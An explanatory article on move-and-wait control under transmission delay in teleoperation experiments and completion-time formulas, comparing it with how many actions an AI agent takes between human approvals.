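# Move-and-wait strategies and how many actions an AI agent should take between human approvals

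## What is a move-and-wait strategy, and why compare it with approving an AI agent's actions?

Move-and-wait is a strategy for controlling a distant machine when signals to and from it are noticeably delayed. The operator makes one movement, stops, waits until the result is visible, and then makes the next. Engineers began to study the strategy in the early 1960s, when the United States was planning to use machines on the Moon that people would steer from Earth. It is slow because every stop lasts at least as long as the delay. The operator can stop less often by making longer movements, but a longer movement made without feedback is more likely to end in the wrong place.

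A person who supervises an AI agent must similarly decide how many actions it may take before it stops for human approval. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking one action after another on a computer.

### An arm on the Moon

An operator on Earth has to pick up a rock on the Moon with a mechanical arm. He moves a handle, the command travels to the Moon, the arm moves, and a camera sends the picture back. Black (1970), *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, gives the round trip through a relay satellite as five to six seconds. The distance alone accounts for about half of that, based on the 1.28 seconds each way that Adams (1961), *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, uses. The time between the operator's command and when he can see its result is the *delay*, written D.

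Reaching for a cup is a *closed-loop* movement, which means that the person gets continuous feedback and can correct each small error as it arises. Throwing a ball is *open-loop*, because nothing the thrower sees after letting go can change where the ball goes. The lunar operator would like to work in closed loop, as he does at home, but his feedback is several seconds old.

Suppose he tries when the delay is five seconds, the rock lies 10 centimetres to the right, and the arm travels at 2 centimetres a second while he pushes the handle. For the first five seconds the picture does not change. Then the arm on the screen starts to move, and it reaches the rock ten seconds after he began pushing, so he lets go. By then he has commanded 20 centimetres of travel, so the arm will end up 10 centimetres too far to the right. He reverses, lets go when the picture again shows the arm over the rock,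 and the arm ends up 10 centimetres too far to the left. If he carries on this way, the arm never settles, because he keeps correcting an error that his earlier commands have already removed. Each overshoot equals the arm's speed multiplied by the delay.

He could avoid this by working out where the arm really is. Adams, whose example was a vehicle that a driver on Earth steers across the Moon by television, set out what the driver would have to do. Call the one-way lag θ. At time t he sees the vehicle as it was at t − θ, and whatever he commands now will reach it at t + θ. To steer properly he must know where the vehicle will be at that later moment:

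position at t + θ = position on the screen + all movement commanded between t − 2θ and t

So the driver has to remember every command he sent during the last full delay, about two and a half seconds for the Moon without a relay, and mentally adjust the picture for them while he keeps driving. Adams called this "mental gymnastics". It also assumes that the vehicle follows commands exactly, which Adams thought unlikely on open ground. At very low speeds, the vehicle moves so little during the delay that the driver can ignore the problem, but the problem grows with speed and rougher terrain.

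Control engineers have a more general account of the same failure. A controller normally pushes against the error: if the arm is too far right, it pushes left. Penin and Matsumoto (2002), in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, a survey for Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, explain what happens when an error swings from side to side and the delay lasts half of one full swing. The push to the left then arrives when the arm is already on the left, and every correction enlarges the error it should reduce. (The swing in the example above is slower, at four times the delay, because the arm's own travel adds a further lag.)

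Delays far shorter than the lunar one disrupt people's control. Penin and Matsumoto report that operators in the early experiments could not coordinate hand and eye in continuous control at a delay of 0.3 seconds. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports a similar threshold for people driving a mobile robot, whose speed and accuracy first dropped measurably at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Overshoot is still the typical symptom. According to *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026), people tend to experience late feedback as a change in how strongly the machine responds to their hand, and making the machine move less than the hand reduces the overshoot.

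Feedback through touch has the same problem. If a distant arm meets resistance and the control handle pushes back seconds later, the push disturbs whatever the operator is doing by then. Sheridan notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that continuous force feedback with this delay causes instability that an operator using move-and-wait would have avoided.

### Moving, then waiting

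There are two simple ways to solve the lunar operator's problem. One is to move the arm slowly. At 2 millimetres a second the overshoot shrinks to 1 centimetre, but the arm takes 50 seconds to reach the rock. The other is to stop steering by the picture while the arm is moving. The operator judges the distance, pushes the handle for about five seconds, then lets go and waits another five for the picture to catch up. It shows the arm perhaps 1 centimetre short, so he pushes for half a second more and waits again. He sees the arm in place fifteen and a half seconds after he began.

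This strategy is called *move-and-wait*. The operator makes one open-loop movement, stops until its result is visible, and then makes the next. Hall (2004), in *Model Following Control Strategies and Human Interface Techniques*, describes it as waiting to view the results of one command before issuing the next. The *number of waits*, N, is how many times the operator stops for feedback before the task is done, which was two in the example. N depends on how accurate each movement is and how precise the end position has to be.

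People seem to adopt the method without being taught it. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most of his operators did so, as did all of Black's. Waiting removes the main cause of the oscillation, because the operator never acts on a picture that doesn't yet show the effects of his earlier commands. But he spends that time doing nothing, and *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) describes this as giving up efficiency for stability.

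In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1966) credits Ferrell with showing that a transmission delay only makes remote manipulation slower. Some engineers had supposed that it would make the work impossible. McCandlish adds that the extra time might be intolerable when the delay is long and the task is complex. To reduce that time, he tried letting the machine do more between human commands.

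His subjects used a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to put a block into a hole. They could steer the fingers themselves or call one of three short programs: one grasped and lifted the block, another searched for the hole, and the third lowered the block and let go. These programs relied on simulated sensors at the site, so they could run without waiting for delayed signals from the subject. The subject could switch a program off, and otherwise got control back when it finished. McCandlish wrote that the human could thus stop being an "operator" and become a "supervisor".

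This arrangement is called *supervisory control*. The human sets goals and checks results, and in between the machine uses feedback to control its own actions. In Sheridan's description, the human sends goals, constraints and suggestions, and the machine reports what it has accomplished and where it had difficulty. One of McCandlish's programs resembles a single long movement to the supervisor on Earth, who starts it and learns afterwards how it went, but at the site it is a closed-loop process that corrects itself as it goes.

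### An AI agent between two checks

An AI agent on a computer also works in a loop. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form. The agent receives a picture of the screen, a model chooses the next action based on the picture and the user's instructions, and the agent clicks or types. It then receives a new picture and repeats the process. On a hotel-booking website, for instance, it enters the destination city, reads the resulting page and continues from there.

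An *action* is a single operation on the agent's surroundings, such as a click, a command or an edit to a file. A *block* is the run of actions between two human checks, and the *step size*, k, is the number of actions in a block. A *check* is any point at which the agent stops for a human. It may be an *approval*, where the human gives permission before the agent carries out an action or a block, or a *review*, where the human inspects the work afterwards. Zhou and colleagues' "confirmation" is mostly review, since the user looks at steps the agent has already taken.

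Zhou and colleagues say that long tasks often run to 30 steps and take between 10 and 30 minutes. Suppose an agent has 30 actions to carry out, gets the twelfth wrong, and builds everything afterwards on the mistake. Suppose also that the human notices the mistake at the first opportunity, though real people don't always do so.

If the human approves every action beforehand, they reject the mistaken twelfth action before it happens. No work is lost, but the agent has to stop 30 times. If the human reviews blocks of ten, they find the mistake after the twentieth action, and the agent has to repeat nine actions, from the twelfth to the twentieth. With a single review at the end, the agent stops once but has to repeat 19 actions. The human also has to find the mistake, which is harder in a record of 30 actions than in a record of ten. *Rework* means both finding the error and repeating the actions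 from the error onward.

Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use three existing agents for this kind of work. The participants confirmed every step in the first task and only the end result in the other four. When something had gone wrong, they mostly read the agent's history from the beginning to find the error, corrected it and had the later steps redone. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. One of them complained that the agent had continued through a series of problems and produced something far from what they wanted, when stopping earlier would have given them a chance to explain. Another participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Eight people are too few to show how common these views are, but their complaints match the two drawbacks in the example.

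Most of the nine agent systems that the same researchers tried ran a task from start to finish. Some paused, but only when they could not continue without a password or payment details, so a pause did not mean that the work so far needed checking. Users could also interrupt at any time. Six of the eight participants said this left them unsure when to check, so anyone who wanted to catch an error early had to keep watching.

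How much this matters depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates mostly between 30 and 60 percent for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 on benchmarks of long computer tasks. Those models are old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to a current agent's. To choose a step size, a supervisor needs the error rate of the agent in use, on the kind of work it is doing.

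The delay, D, also needs a slightly different definition for an agent. It is the time between the agent stopping and the human answering, excluding the time spent on the review. Distance adds little to this delay, because the agent's message reaches the user's screen almost at once. The agent waits because the user is in a meeting, asleep or busy with something else. D may be a few seconds if the user is watching the screen and many hours if they have gone home.

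### The comparison

Both supervisors lose a fixed amount of time or attention at each stop, and they lose more to errors as the stops get further apart. The lunar operator waits through one delay per stop, and the further he moves the arm without feedback, the larger the error he is likely to find when the picture catches up. Each time the agent stops for approval, it sits idle and takes up its supervisor's attention, and the more actions there are in a block, the more there may be to search through and repeat. With very small steps, nearly all of the loss comes from stopping. Larger steps reduce that loss, but if they are too large, they risk adding more through errors than they save. An intermediate step size may keep the total loss lowest, and it should be larger when each stop takes more time or attention and smaller when errors are frequent.

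This is an analogy, and its limits need testing before anyone applies a number from the teleoperation experiments to AI agents. The subjects in those experiments moved blocks and pegs with mechanical hands, and they could usually correct a misplaced arm by moving it back and waiting once more. Some of an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone even if the supervisor checks right away.

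## What did the experiments with delayed manipulators find?

Research on delayed manipulation began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long a simple handling task took when the machine's response reached the operator late. Their "minimal manipulator" could move in two directions and grasp. According to *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* (2020), motors drove its two parallel fingers, and the experimenters delayed the operator's commands to it.

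Sheridan and Ferrell concluded that under certain circumstances they could predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay. This suggests that people made much the same movements as they did without a delay and added waits between them. Such predictions would have been impossible if the delay had confused people.

Ferrell continued the work in a doctoral thesis, which Sheridan supervised, and published a paper under the same title in 1965. According to Leslie's *Effects of Time Delay in the Visual Feedback Loop* (1966), Ferrell used delays of 0.3, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and eight of his nine operators, who could work at their own pace, discovered move-and-wait independently and used it consistently.

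The other strategy was to move slowly, but Ferrell found two drawbacks to it. Operators still had to remember their recent movements, and they made wrong corrections if they lost track. They also found moving slowly more frustrating and upsetting than stopping to wait.

Ferrell could accurately predict how long both simple and complex tasks would take with a delay, using data he had collected without one. He based the prediction on the length of the delay, the time the task took without it and the number of open-loop moves the task needed. But his machine was so simple that the result might not have held for an arm that could go wrong in more ways.

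### A full mechanical arm

Black tested this in 1970 under Sheridan's supervision. He used an arm with six degrees of freedom, so its hand could move in three directions and turn about three axes. It copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand closely enough for Black to ignore the tracking errors. It could also pass forces back to the operator's hand, but Black switched this off.

The operator sat behind black drapes and watched the arm on a television monitor, with white noise in his earphones to cover the sound of the motors. To make the delay, Black ran a single video tape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture and the second played it back 67 centimetres further along the tape. The tape moved at 19 centimetres a second, so the operator saw the picture 3.5 seconds late. Black could also use the recording of every trial to count the waits and check his timings.

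There were three tasks, each in an easier and a harder version:

- stacking one wooden cube on another, with sides of 3.8 or 1.3 centimetres
- moving a peg 1.3 centimetres thick into a hole 2.5 or 1.6 centimetres wide
- placing a plate over an upright peg of the same thickness, with a hole in the plate of 2.5 or 1.6 centimetres

Three male students did each version ten times with the delay and ten times without, for a total of 360 trials. None had operated a remote manipulator before, and each practised for four and a half hours before the trials. Black varied the starting positions so that nobody could memorise the movements and perform them without looking.

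Black did not tell his subjects how to deal with the delay, and they did not know about the earlier studies. All three adopted move-and-wait, as did everyone in his preliminary tests. Their first moves were too large in every direction, but the overshoot shrank with practice. They crossed open space in large, careless moves and then made many small ones to line up the object, waiting after each. They also moved in several directions at once, and Black thought it would have been difficult to train them to align the arm in one direction at a time.

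The subjects found the move-and-wait strategy without help, but the conditions favoured it. Black asked for speed without errors, and he ended and later repeated any trial in which a wrong move upset the objects so badly that the task changed. He paid two dollars a session however long it took, so a student who rushed and failed earned less per hour. Nothing in the task changed while the subjects waited.

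### Where the time went

The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. The factor was within 10 percent of ten in four of the six versions. Black called the closeness to ten a coincidence, since a different delay would have produced a different factor.

His result about waits is more useful. When he plotted average completion time against the average number of waits, the points lay close to a straight line. They included averages for whole tasks and for three parts of each task: grasping the object, transporting it and positioning it. The line held for both large and small objects.

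Some of this was bound to happen. Each wait lasted about 3.5 seconds, so a task with more waits had to take longer, and the times for whole tasks were sums of the times for their parts. The relationship could still have been loose, if operators had moved for a long time between waits in some tasks and only briefly in others. Black found instead that waiting took up nearly the same share of the total time in all three tasks, at both scales. If that share is s, the completion time T follows from the delay D and the number of waits N:

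T = D × N / s

If s is 80 percent, each wait accounts for about 4.4 seconds of the task, of which the operator spends 3.5 waiting and 0.9 moving. He would therefore save little time by moving the arm faster, and much more by needing one fewer wait.

The number of waits probably also explains why completion times became less predictable with the delay. Relative to its average, completion time varied about 1.4 times as much with the delay as without it in the easier versions, and 1.5 times as much in the harder ones. The number of waits varied by about the same proportion as the times, so when a student took much longer than usual over the same task, he had probably needed more corrections.

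The delay slowed precise work most. Positioning took a larger share of the time than it did without the delay, and transport took a smaller share. The delay also made students take longer to carry the peg towards a small hole, by 1.9 seconds on average, whereas the size of the hole had made no difference to carrying time without a delay. Black attributed this to the students becoming more cautious as they approached the hole, and said that one extra wait in every second attempt would account for the difference.

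The statistical evidence on precision is more mixed. When the students placed the plate over the peg without a delay, the size of the hole had no clear effect on positioning time. Chance could have produced a difference as large as the one Black measured up to 30 percent of the time. With the delay, that figure was below 2.5 percent, which fits the idea that a delay magnifies small differences in difficulty. But in the peg task, hole size had a very clear effect without the delay and a weak one with it.

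Black suspected that the television picture was a cause, because it gave little sense of depth. Students often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it, whatever the hole's size. Without a delay, they had learned to find the right depth by moving quickly back and forth around it, which a 3.5-second delay made impossible. They may also have been careless with the larger hole because it looked easy. The three students responded differently to the change in hole size, and with so few people Black could not separate their individual differences from the effect of hole size.

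They may also not have been fully trained. Black believed that their learning had levelled off before he began recording, but sessions of 20 trials took nearly an hour early on and less than 30 minutes later. Quicker preparation between trials may explain part of that drop. Because he mixed the order of the tasks and ran delayed and undelayed trials in the same sessions, continued learning should not have biased the comparison much. But it does make the absolute times a less reliable guide to how long an experienced operator would need.

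A more important limit is that Black repeated the trials that went badly wrong and reported times and numbers of waits only for the attempts that succeeded. His results therefore show how long careful work takes under a delay, but they leave out the harm done by a failed attempt, which could be much greater for an operator who has only one rock to pick up or who might break the arm.

### Trouble during the wait

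Waiting was difficult because the arm copied the operator's hand continuously. He had to hold his hand still for 3.5 seconds after every move, or the arm would leave the position he had just chosen. The students drifted even though they could steady the control with their left hand. Breathing alone could move the control enough to spoil an accurate alignment. The problem grew as they tired, and Black expected it to grow with longer delays too. He recommended a fingertip brake that would lock the arm while the operator waited.

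The move-and-wait strategy assumes that nothing changes between the end of a move and the moment the operator sees its result. If his hand drifts during the wait, the picture shows a position the arm has already left, so his next correction starts from the wrong place.

The other problem was that students could jam the arm without feeling it. If a student held the control lower than the surface of the table, the motors pressed the jaws hard against the table, and the arm could then move only upwards. The control passed no force back to his hand, so he couldn't tell how tightly the arm was stuck. He made a move, waited, saw that nothing had happened and tried again. He sometimes repeated this for several cycles, especially when he believed the arm was in a good position and was afraid that lifting it would lose that position.

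The operator could see from the picture that the move had failed, but not why, so he could not use the wait to correct the fault. Better information would have saved him more time here than a shorter delay. Black proposed a simple visual display of force, which would warn the operator without pushing on his hand and so avoid the instability that Ferrell had found with delayed force feedback.

### When people wait, and when they don't

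Black's experiment never required the students to work without waiting, so it could not show how much accuracy the strategy preserves. A later study of remote surgery comes closer to showing this. Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014), in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, asked people to guide a robot arm along a set path with a hand-held controller, at delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They measured the time taken, how far the arm travelled and its average distance from the set path.

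In early trials, subjects adopted a strategy that Korte and colleagues call move-and-pause when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. They took longer but kept to the path. The researchers then imposed a pace and a 90-second limit to stop them from pausing. Accuracy tended to fall substantially at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some subjects could not finish in time. The pauses had apparently been protecting their accuracy, though the pressure of the time limit may also have caused some of the loss. Practised operators did much better than novices.

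The delay at which people start to wait varies between studies. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, Ichihara and Miura (2025) had eight students without surgical experience sew stitches in a simulated bowel at seven delays from 0 to 300 milliseconds, and analysed the results of seven of the students. Completion time rose over the whole range of delays. The error in placing the stitches rose between 0 and 100 milliseconds but showed no significant rise after that. They report that many participants adopted move-and-wait at 200 and 300 milliseconds, and they think this is why the error stopped growing.

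If Ichihara and Miura are right, people lose accuracy at short delays before they change how they work. They also suggest that participants did not notice the loss in their right hand at delays of up to 150 milliseconds, which they infer from activity in a brain region that combines sight with the sense of where the hand is. This result is tentative because the study had only seven participants and measured awareness indirectly. They measured time, error and brain activity but not the pauses themselves, so the link between pausing and steady accuracy remains an interpretation.

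In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation* (Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher, 2020), participants found ways to cope with a slow robot but developed no strategy for one that started late. They held a motion controller and moved their own arm, and a robot arm copied the movement. In some conditions the robot started late, with a total delay of 250, 500 or 750 milliseconds. In others it started promptly but moved more slowly than the person. The participants put foam blocks into a toy bin, stirred in a cake pan and traced three joined-up letters.

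This is an exception to the claim that people discover move-and-wait by themselves. The delay alone cannot explain it, because at 750 milliseconds it was more than twice the longest delay in the stitching experiment. Other differences between the experiments might explain it. Rakita and colleagues gave people a single training task, which they could perform up to three times, and then took them through seven conditions in random order with a limit of one minute per task, whereas Black's subjects had hours of practice with one fixed delay. Stirring and tracing are also continuous movements with no natural place to stop, while a peg can stay above its hole as the operator looks. People are also inclined to move as usual when the arm they control copies their own.

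Together, these experiments support a narrower claim than the early ones alone. People tend to adopt a move-and-wait strategy unprompted when the delay is long enough to be obvious, they can set their own pace, and the task can be divided into steps. Designers cannot count on this when the delay is a fraction of a second or people are under time pressure.

### Targets that move during the wait

Waiting slowed the student down, but Black's pegs and blocks stayed still, so the delayed picture eventually showed their current positions. With a moving target, waiting can also reduce accuracy, because the target may no longer be where the picture shows it.

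In the early driving experiments, the vehicle kept rolling, so the next bend came closer whether or not the driver was ready. Leslie reports that Adams's subjects, travelling at 0.8 metres a second, kept to the course 98 percent of the time without a delay and 25 percent of the time with a two-second delay. They still tried to wait, often by taking the course's smooth curves in separate steps. In a later experiment by Braisted, another early researcher on lunar vehicles, drivers commanded a large turn and then, if they could, waited to see the result before the next one. They drove better when the course let them wait.

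In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues mounted four surgical practice tasks on a platform that swung from side to side 12 times a minute, to roughly imitate breathing and other movement inside a patient. The 34 participants ranged from medical students to senior surgeons. In the most complex task, they moved rings from one set of rods to another, passing each ring between two instruments. This took 40.7 seconds without a delay, 47.0 seconds with a delay of 70 milliseconds and 58.7 seconds with a delay of 150 milliseconds. The instruments also travelled further as the delay grew, which Nankaku and colleagues attribute to unintended back-and-forth movement. Faults such as dropped rings rose steeply between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

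Nankaku and colleagues concluded that delays of up to 100 milliseconds may be acceptable, a stricter limit than the 200 to 500 milliseconds found acceptable in earlier studies with still targets. The movement may not account for the whole difference, because the earlier studies used different robots and tasks, and Nankaku's team did not repeat its own tasks on a still platform. The team also tested the delays in the same rising order each time, which mixes their effect with those of practice and fatigue. The delays were short compared with the platform's full swing of five seconds, so a surgeon with a 300-millisecond delay saw the platform nearly where it was. With Black's delay of 3.5 seconds, the platform would have gone through most of a swing before the picture caught up.

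Leslie had tested such long delays in 1965, and he varied how quickly the target moved. His subjects sat in front of two rows of eleven lights. A tape lit the upper row one light at a time, in an unpredictable order, and the subject turned a knob to light the matching lamp in the lower row. The lower row responded after a delay of 0 to 10 seconds. Each target light stayed on for one of several periods before the next replaced it, and Leslie counted how many the subject hit.

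Leslie expected people to keep up as long as the target stayed put for one delay plus a reaction time of about 0.3 seconds, enough time to make one move and see its result. At least 23 students took the main test. The last column of the table shows how long the target had to stay put for them to hit it about 71 percent of the time, a threshold he borrowed from electronics.

| Delay (seconds) | Leslie's expectation (seconds) | Measured (seconds) |
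|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| 0.27 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 2.6 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 5.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 10.0 | 10.3 | 19 |

The students took roughly two to three and a half times as long as he had expected, apparently because some approached the target in small steps and others overshot and then corrected. Anyone who waited to see the result of each step before making the next added another delay, and the target often moved before they reached it. With a delay of 2.6 seconds, about the round-trip delay to the Moon without a relay, the students could not keep up with a target that moved every three seconds, although that interval left time for one move and one wait.

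Leslie also gave the students harder courses, with more of the very short periods, at the same delays, and they generally did worse. He thought that a light that stayed on for a long time let them see how far a given turn of the knob took them, and that they later used this knowledge on lights too brief for any feedback. The harder courses gave them fewer chances to learn this. A wait could therefore improve later open-loop moves as well as correct the last one.

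While designing the knob, Leslie found that people would stop using the delayed feedback if they could. His five trial subjects gripped the early versions firmly, imagined a pointer attached to their hand, and soon ignored the lower row of lights. One told him that after using the lights to calibrate himself, he would do better with them switched off. Leslie wanted to study delayed sight, so he hid a large, light, nearly frictionless knob behind a narrow window, where subjects could turn it only with a fingertip and had to shift the finger to cover the full range. His figures therefore apply to people who could not easily tell by feel how far they had moved.

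## How do the size of a move and the delay determine completion time?

Completion time in Black's experiment rose in a straight line with the number of waits, but he could count the waits only once a trial was over. Anyone planning a task wants to know beforehand how long it will take. Sheridan and Ferrell had proposed a formula for this in 1963:

T = T₀ + N × (R + D)

T is the completion time with a delay of D, and T₀ is the completion time for the same task without the delay. N is the number of waits, and R is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. T₀ and N depend on the task's difficulty but not on D.

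In the rock example, the lunar operator moved the arm for 5.5 seconds and waited 5 seconds twice, for a total of 15.5 seconds. The formula adds a reaction time to each wait and gives 15.9 seconds.

If the number of waits, N, stays the same, each extra second of delay adds N seconds to the task, so an experimenter can estimate N by timing the same task at two delays. In Leslie's test with the lamps, a target had to stay in place for 10 seconds when the delay was 5 seconds, and for 19 seconds when the delay was 10. The extra five seconds of delay added nine seconds, so his students apparently needed to look at the result about twice, though he had expected them to need only one look. At delays below a second, the times rose more steeply, perhaps because people made more corrections when each one took little time.

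The formula also explains why Black's tasks took ten times as long with a delay of 3.5 seconds, and why he was right to call the number a coincidence. If T is ten times T₀, the waits account for nine times T₀. Each wait lasts 3.7 seconds, including the reaction time, so there must have been one wait for every 0.4 seconds the work would have taken without a delay. At that rate, the same tasks would take about four times T₀ with a delay of one second, and about fifteen times T₀ with the 5.5-second delay of a lunar relay.

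### Difficulty and the number of waits

To use the formula in advance, a planner needs some way to get N from the task itself. Ferrell used an *index of difficulty*, which comes from the psychologist Paul Fitts's work on aimed hand movements in the 1950s. It is the logarithm of the distance to the target divided by the tolerance, which is how far from the exact position the movement may end:

I = log₂(A / W)

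A is the distance and W is the tolerance. Moving a hand 200 millimetres and stopping within 2 millimetres of a mark gives a ratio of 100 and an index of 6.6. Moving it 20 millimetres and stopping within 0.2 millimetres is equally difficult on this measure. The index goes up by one whenever the distance doubles or the tolerance halves.

Fitts found that the time people take to reach a target rises linearly with the index. According to Black, Ferrell found that the number of waits also rises linearly with the index. Ferrell also reported that the number of moves, for movements in one dimension, agreed with the prediction of a simple statistical model.

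The logarithm follows from an assumption about how people miss. Dix (2003), in *A Cybernetic Understanding of Fitts' Law*, treats an ordinary reach as a series of short open-loop movements, because the hand has already travelled most of the way before the brain can act on what the eye sees. He assumes that the error of each movement is proportional to its length. Suppose that each move leaves an error equal to a fraction f of the distance attempted. After one move the operator is f × A from the target, after two moves f × f × A, and so on, until the remaining distance is within the tolerance. The number of moves is then

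N = log(A / W) / log(1 / f)

rounded up to a whole number. Each move reduces the remaining distance by the same factor, so a target ten times as far away takes only a fixed number of extra moves.

In Dix's slightly different version, a person deliberately aims short of the target each time and makes the last move when its likely error is smaller than the target. He suspects that people aim short because someone who overshoots a solid object hurts their hand or knocks the object over. The result is the same whether people stop short or overshoot, since only the remaining distance matters.

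### Moving to a single point

In this example with invented numbers, an operator has to move an arm 200 millimetres, with no obstacles in the way, and stop within 2 millimetres of a mark. The delay is 3 seconds and the reaction time is 0.2 seconds, so each wait lasts 3.2 seconds. The operator also waits after the last move to check that it succeeded.

| Error per move | Distance left after each move (mm) | Waits | Time spent on waits (seconds) |
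|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20, 2 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 40, 8, 1.6 | 3 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1, 1.6 | 7 | 22.4 |

A more cautious operator might divide the distance into twenty moves of 10 millimetres and check the picture after each. Every move would end within a millimetre or two of its target, but the twenty waits would take 64 seconds. Even the operator who misses by half the distance every time finishes in about a third of that time. The task requires accuracy only at the end of the last move, so the cautious operator doesn't need to place the arm accurately after each of the first nineteen.

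Small moves would be faster only for an operator with extremely poor aim. An operator who tried to cover the whole remaining distance with each move would need twenty moves if each one left about 79 percent of that distance uncovered.

Dix estimates that a person's own arm covers 70 to 90 percent of the distance to a target before the first correction can take effect, so errors of 10 or 20 percent are realistic. He also suggests a test that works like a delayed manipulator, in which a person looks at an icon on a computer screen, closes their eyes, moves the mouse towards it once, and opens their eyes to see where the pointer is. He reaches a toolbar icon in about three such moves and the smaller button that closes a window in no more than four. This is one man's informal trial with a device he knows well, so it is weak evidence of how a new operator would perform with an unfamiliar manipulator.

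Real errors also vary from move to move, so the same task doesn't always take the same number of waits. As an illustration, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the distance attempted. The operator then lands within the tolerance on the first move about 8 percent of the time, needs two moves about 71 percent of the time, and three or more the remaining 21 percent. The average is 2.1 moves. At 3.2 seconds per wait, luck alone can double or triple the time. This fits Black's finding that completion times varied with the delay by about as much as the number of waits did.

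Black's peg task shows how far a one-dimensional model can be from a real arm. The gap between the peg and the edge of the hole was four times as large in the easier version, so the harder version's index of difficulty is higher by two. If moves miss by 20 percent, the model predicts that this adds less than one wait on average. But Black's variance figures for positioning the peg imply that the smaller hole took about 18 seconds longer, or roughly five waits. This average is unreliable because there were only three students, but it is still much larger than the model predicts.

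The likely reason is that the television picture gave a poor sense of depth. If the students could not see how far the peg was in front of the hole, another move would not reliably bring it closer. Black noted that the index is hard to determine for complex tasks. For such tasks, a planner would do better to count the waits in a few trials.

### Staying on a path

Large first moves work well when only the end position matters, but they fail when the arm must also stay close to a set path, such as when it follows a seam or passes between two fragile objects.

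Take the same 200 millimetres, the same tolerance of 2 millimetres and the same error of 10 percent, but suppose now that the arm must never be more than 2 millimetres to either side of a straight line. A single move of 200 millimetres could end 20 millimetres to one side. The longest move that keeps the error within the tolerance is 20 millimetres, so the operator needs ten moves. In general:

longest safe move = W / f

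N = A × f / W

The ten waits add up to 32 seconds, five times as long as in the positioning task with the same numbers. If the error is 20 percent, the longest safe move shrinks to 10 millimetres, so the operator needs twenty moves, and the caution that wasted time in open space becomes necessary.

A tighter tolerance also adds more waits to the path task than to the positioning task. With an error of 10 percent, reducing the tolerance from 2 millimetres to 1 raises the number of waits from two to three for positioning and from ten to twenty for the path. Many real tasks combine both kinds, as Black's did, with open space to cross first and careful alignment near the target.

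The delay does not appear in the formula for the longest safe move. If it rises from 3 seconds to 6, the ten waits cost 62 seconds instead of 32, and the operator may be tempted to save time with moves of 40 millimetres. That would halve the number of waits, but each move could then end 4 millimetres to one side, twice the distance allowed. The longer delay makes the task slower without making a longer move any safer. (When a mistake costs only the time to redo some work, a longer wait does justify a longer move.)

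A longer delay can require shorter moves, because the operator's hand has more time to drift. If drift uses up half a millimetre of the tolerance, only 1.5 millimetres remain for error in the move. The longest safe move then falls to 15 millimetres, and the path takes fourteen moves instead of ten.

Treating the error as a fixed percentage also hides a risk that builds up over many moves. Suppose the sideways errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the move's length. A 20-millimetre move then ends outside the tolerance about 4.6 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten such moves does so is about 37 percent. To reduce that chance to 4 percent, the operator has to shorten the moves to 13.3 millimetres and make fifteen of them, which adds 48 seconds. The right length therefore depends on how many moves the whole path needs and how much harm a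 single move outside the tolerance would do.

### Fitts's law with a delay

Researchers who study pointing with a mouse or a knob reached a similar formula from another direction. They started with Fitts's law, in which the movement time is a + b × I, where a and b are constants that depend on the person and the device. Hoffmann (1992) added a term for the delay:

T = a + b × I + c × D × I

The new term is the delay multiplied by the difficulty, so a delay adds more time to a hard task than to an easy one. Yamanaka and Stuerzlinger (2024), in *The Effect of Latency on Movement Time in Path-steering*, explain that Hoffmann reached this form by treating a movement to a target as several smaller movements. The delay lengthens each smaller movement, and harder targets need more of them. MacKenzie and Ware, who studied lag in computer interfaces, independently arrived at an equivalent formula.

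Hoffmann's participants turned a knob to move a pen onto a target, with delays of 0.03, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second. His formula accounted for 97 percent of the variation in movement time. MacKenzie and Ware used a mouse and delays of up to 0.225 seconds. Including the delay term raised the correlation between predicted and measured times from 0.56 to 0.97.

The additive formula of Sheridan and Ferrell gives nearly the same result. If the number of waits is proportional to the index of difficulty, N can be written as n × I, where n is the number of waits for each unit of difficulty. Without a delay, Fitts's law gives T₀ = a + b₀ × I, where b₀ is the slope in that case. The additive formula then becomes

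T = a + (b₀ + n × R) × I + n × D × I

This has the same form as Hoffmann's formula, and his constant c corresponds to n. In the positioning example, c would be about 0.3 for an operator whose moves miss by 10 percent and about 0.43 for one whose moves miss by 20 percent. In both formulas, time rises linearly with the delay for a given task and with the difficulty for a given delay.

Dix reaches the same conclusion by adding the device's delay to the normal cycle in which a person sees an error and moves their hand to correct it. If that cycle normally takes 0.2 seconds, a delay of 0.2 seconds doubles the time that each unit of difficulty adds, and a delay of 3 seconds multiplies it by 16.

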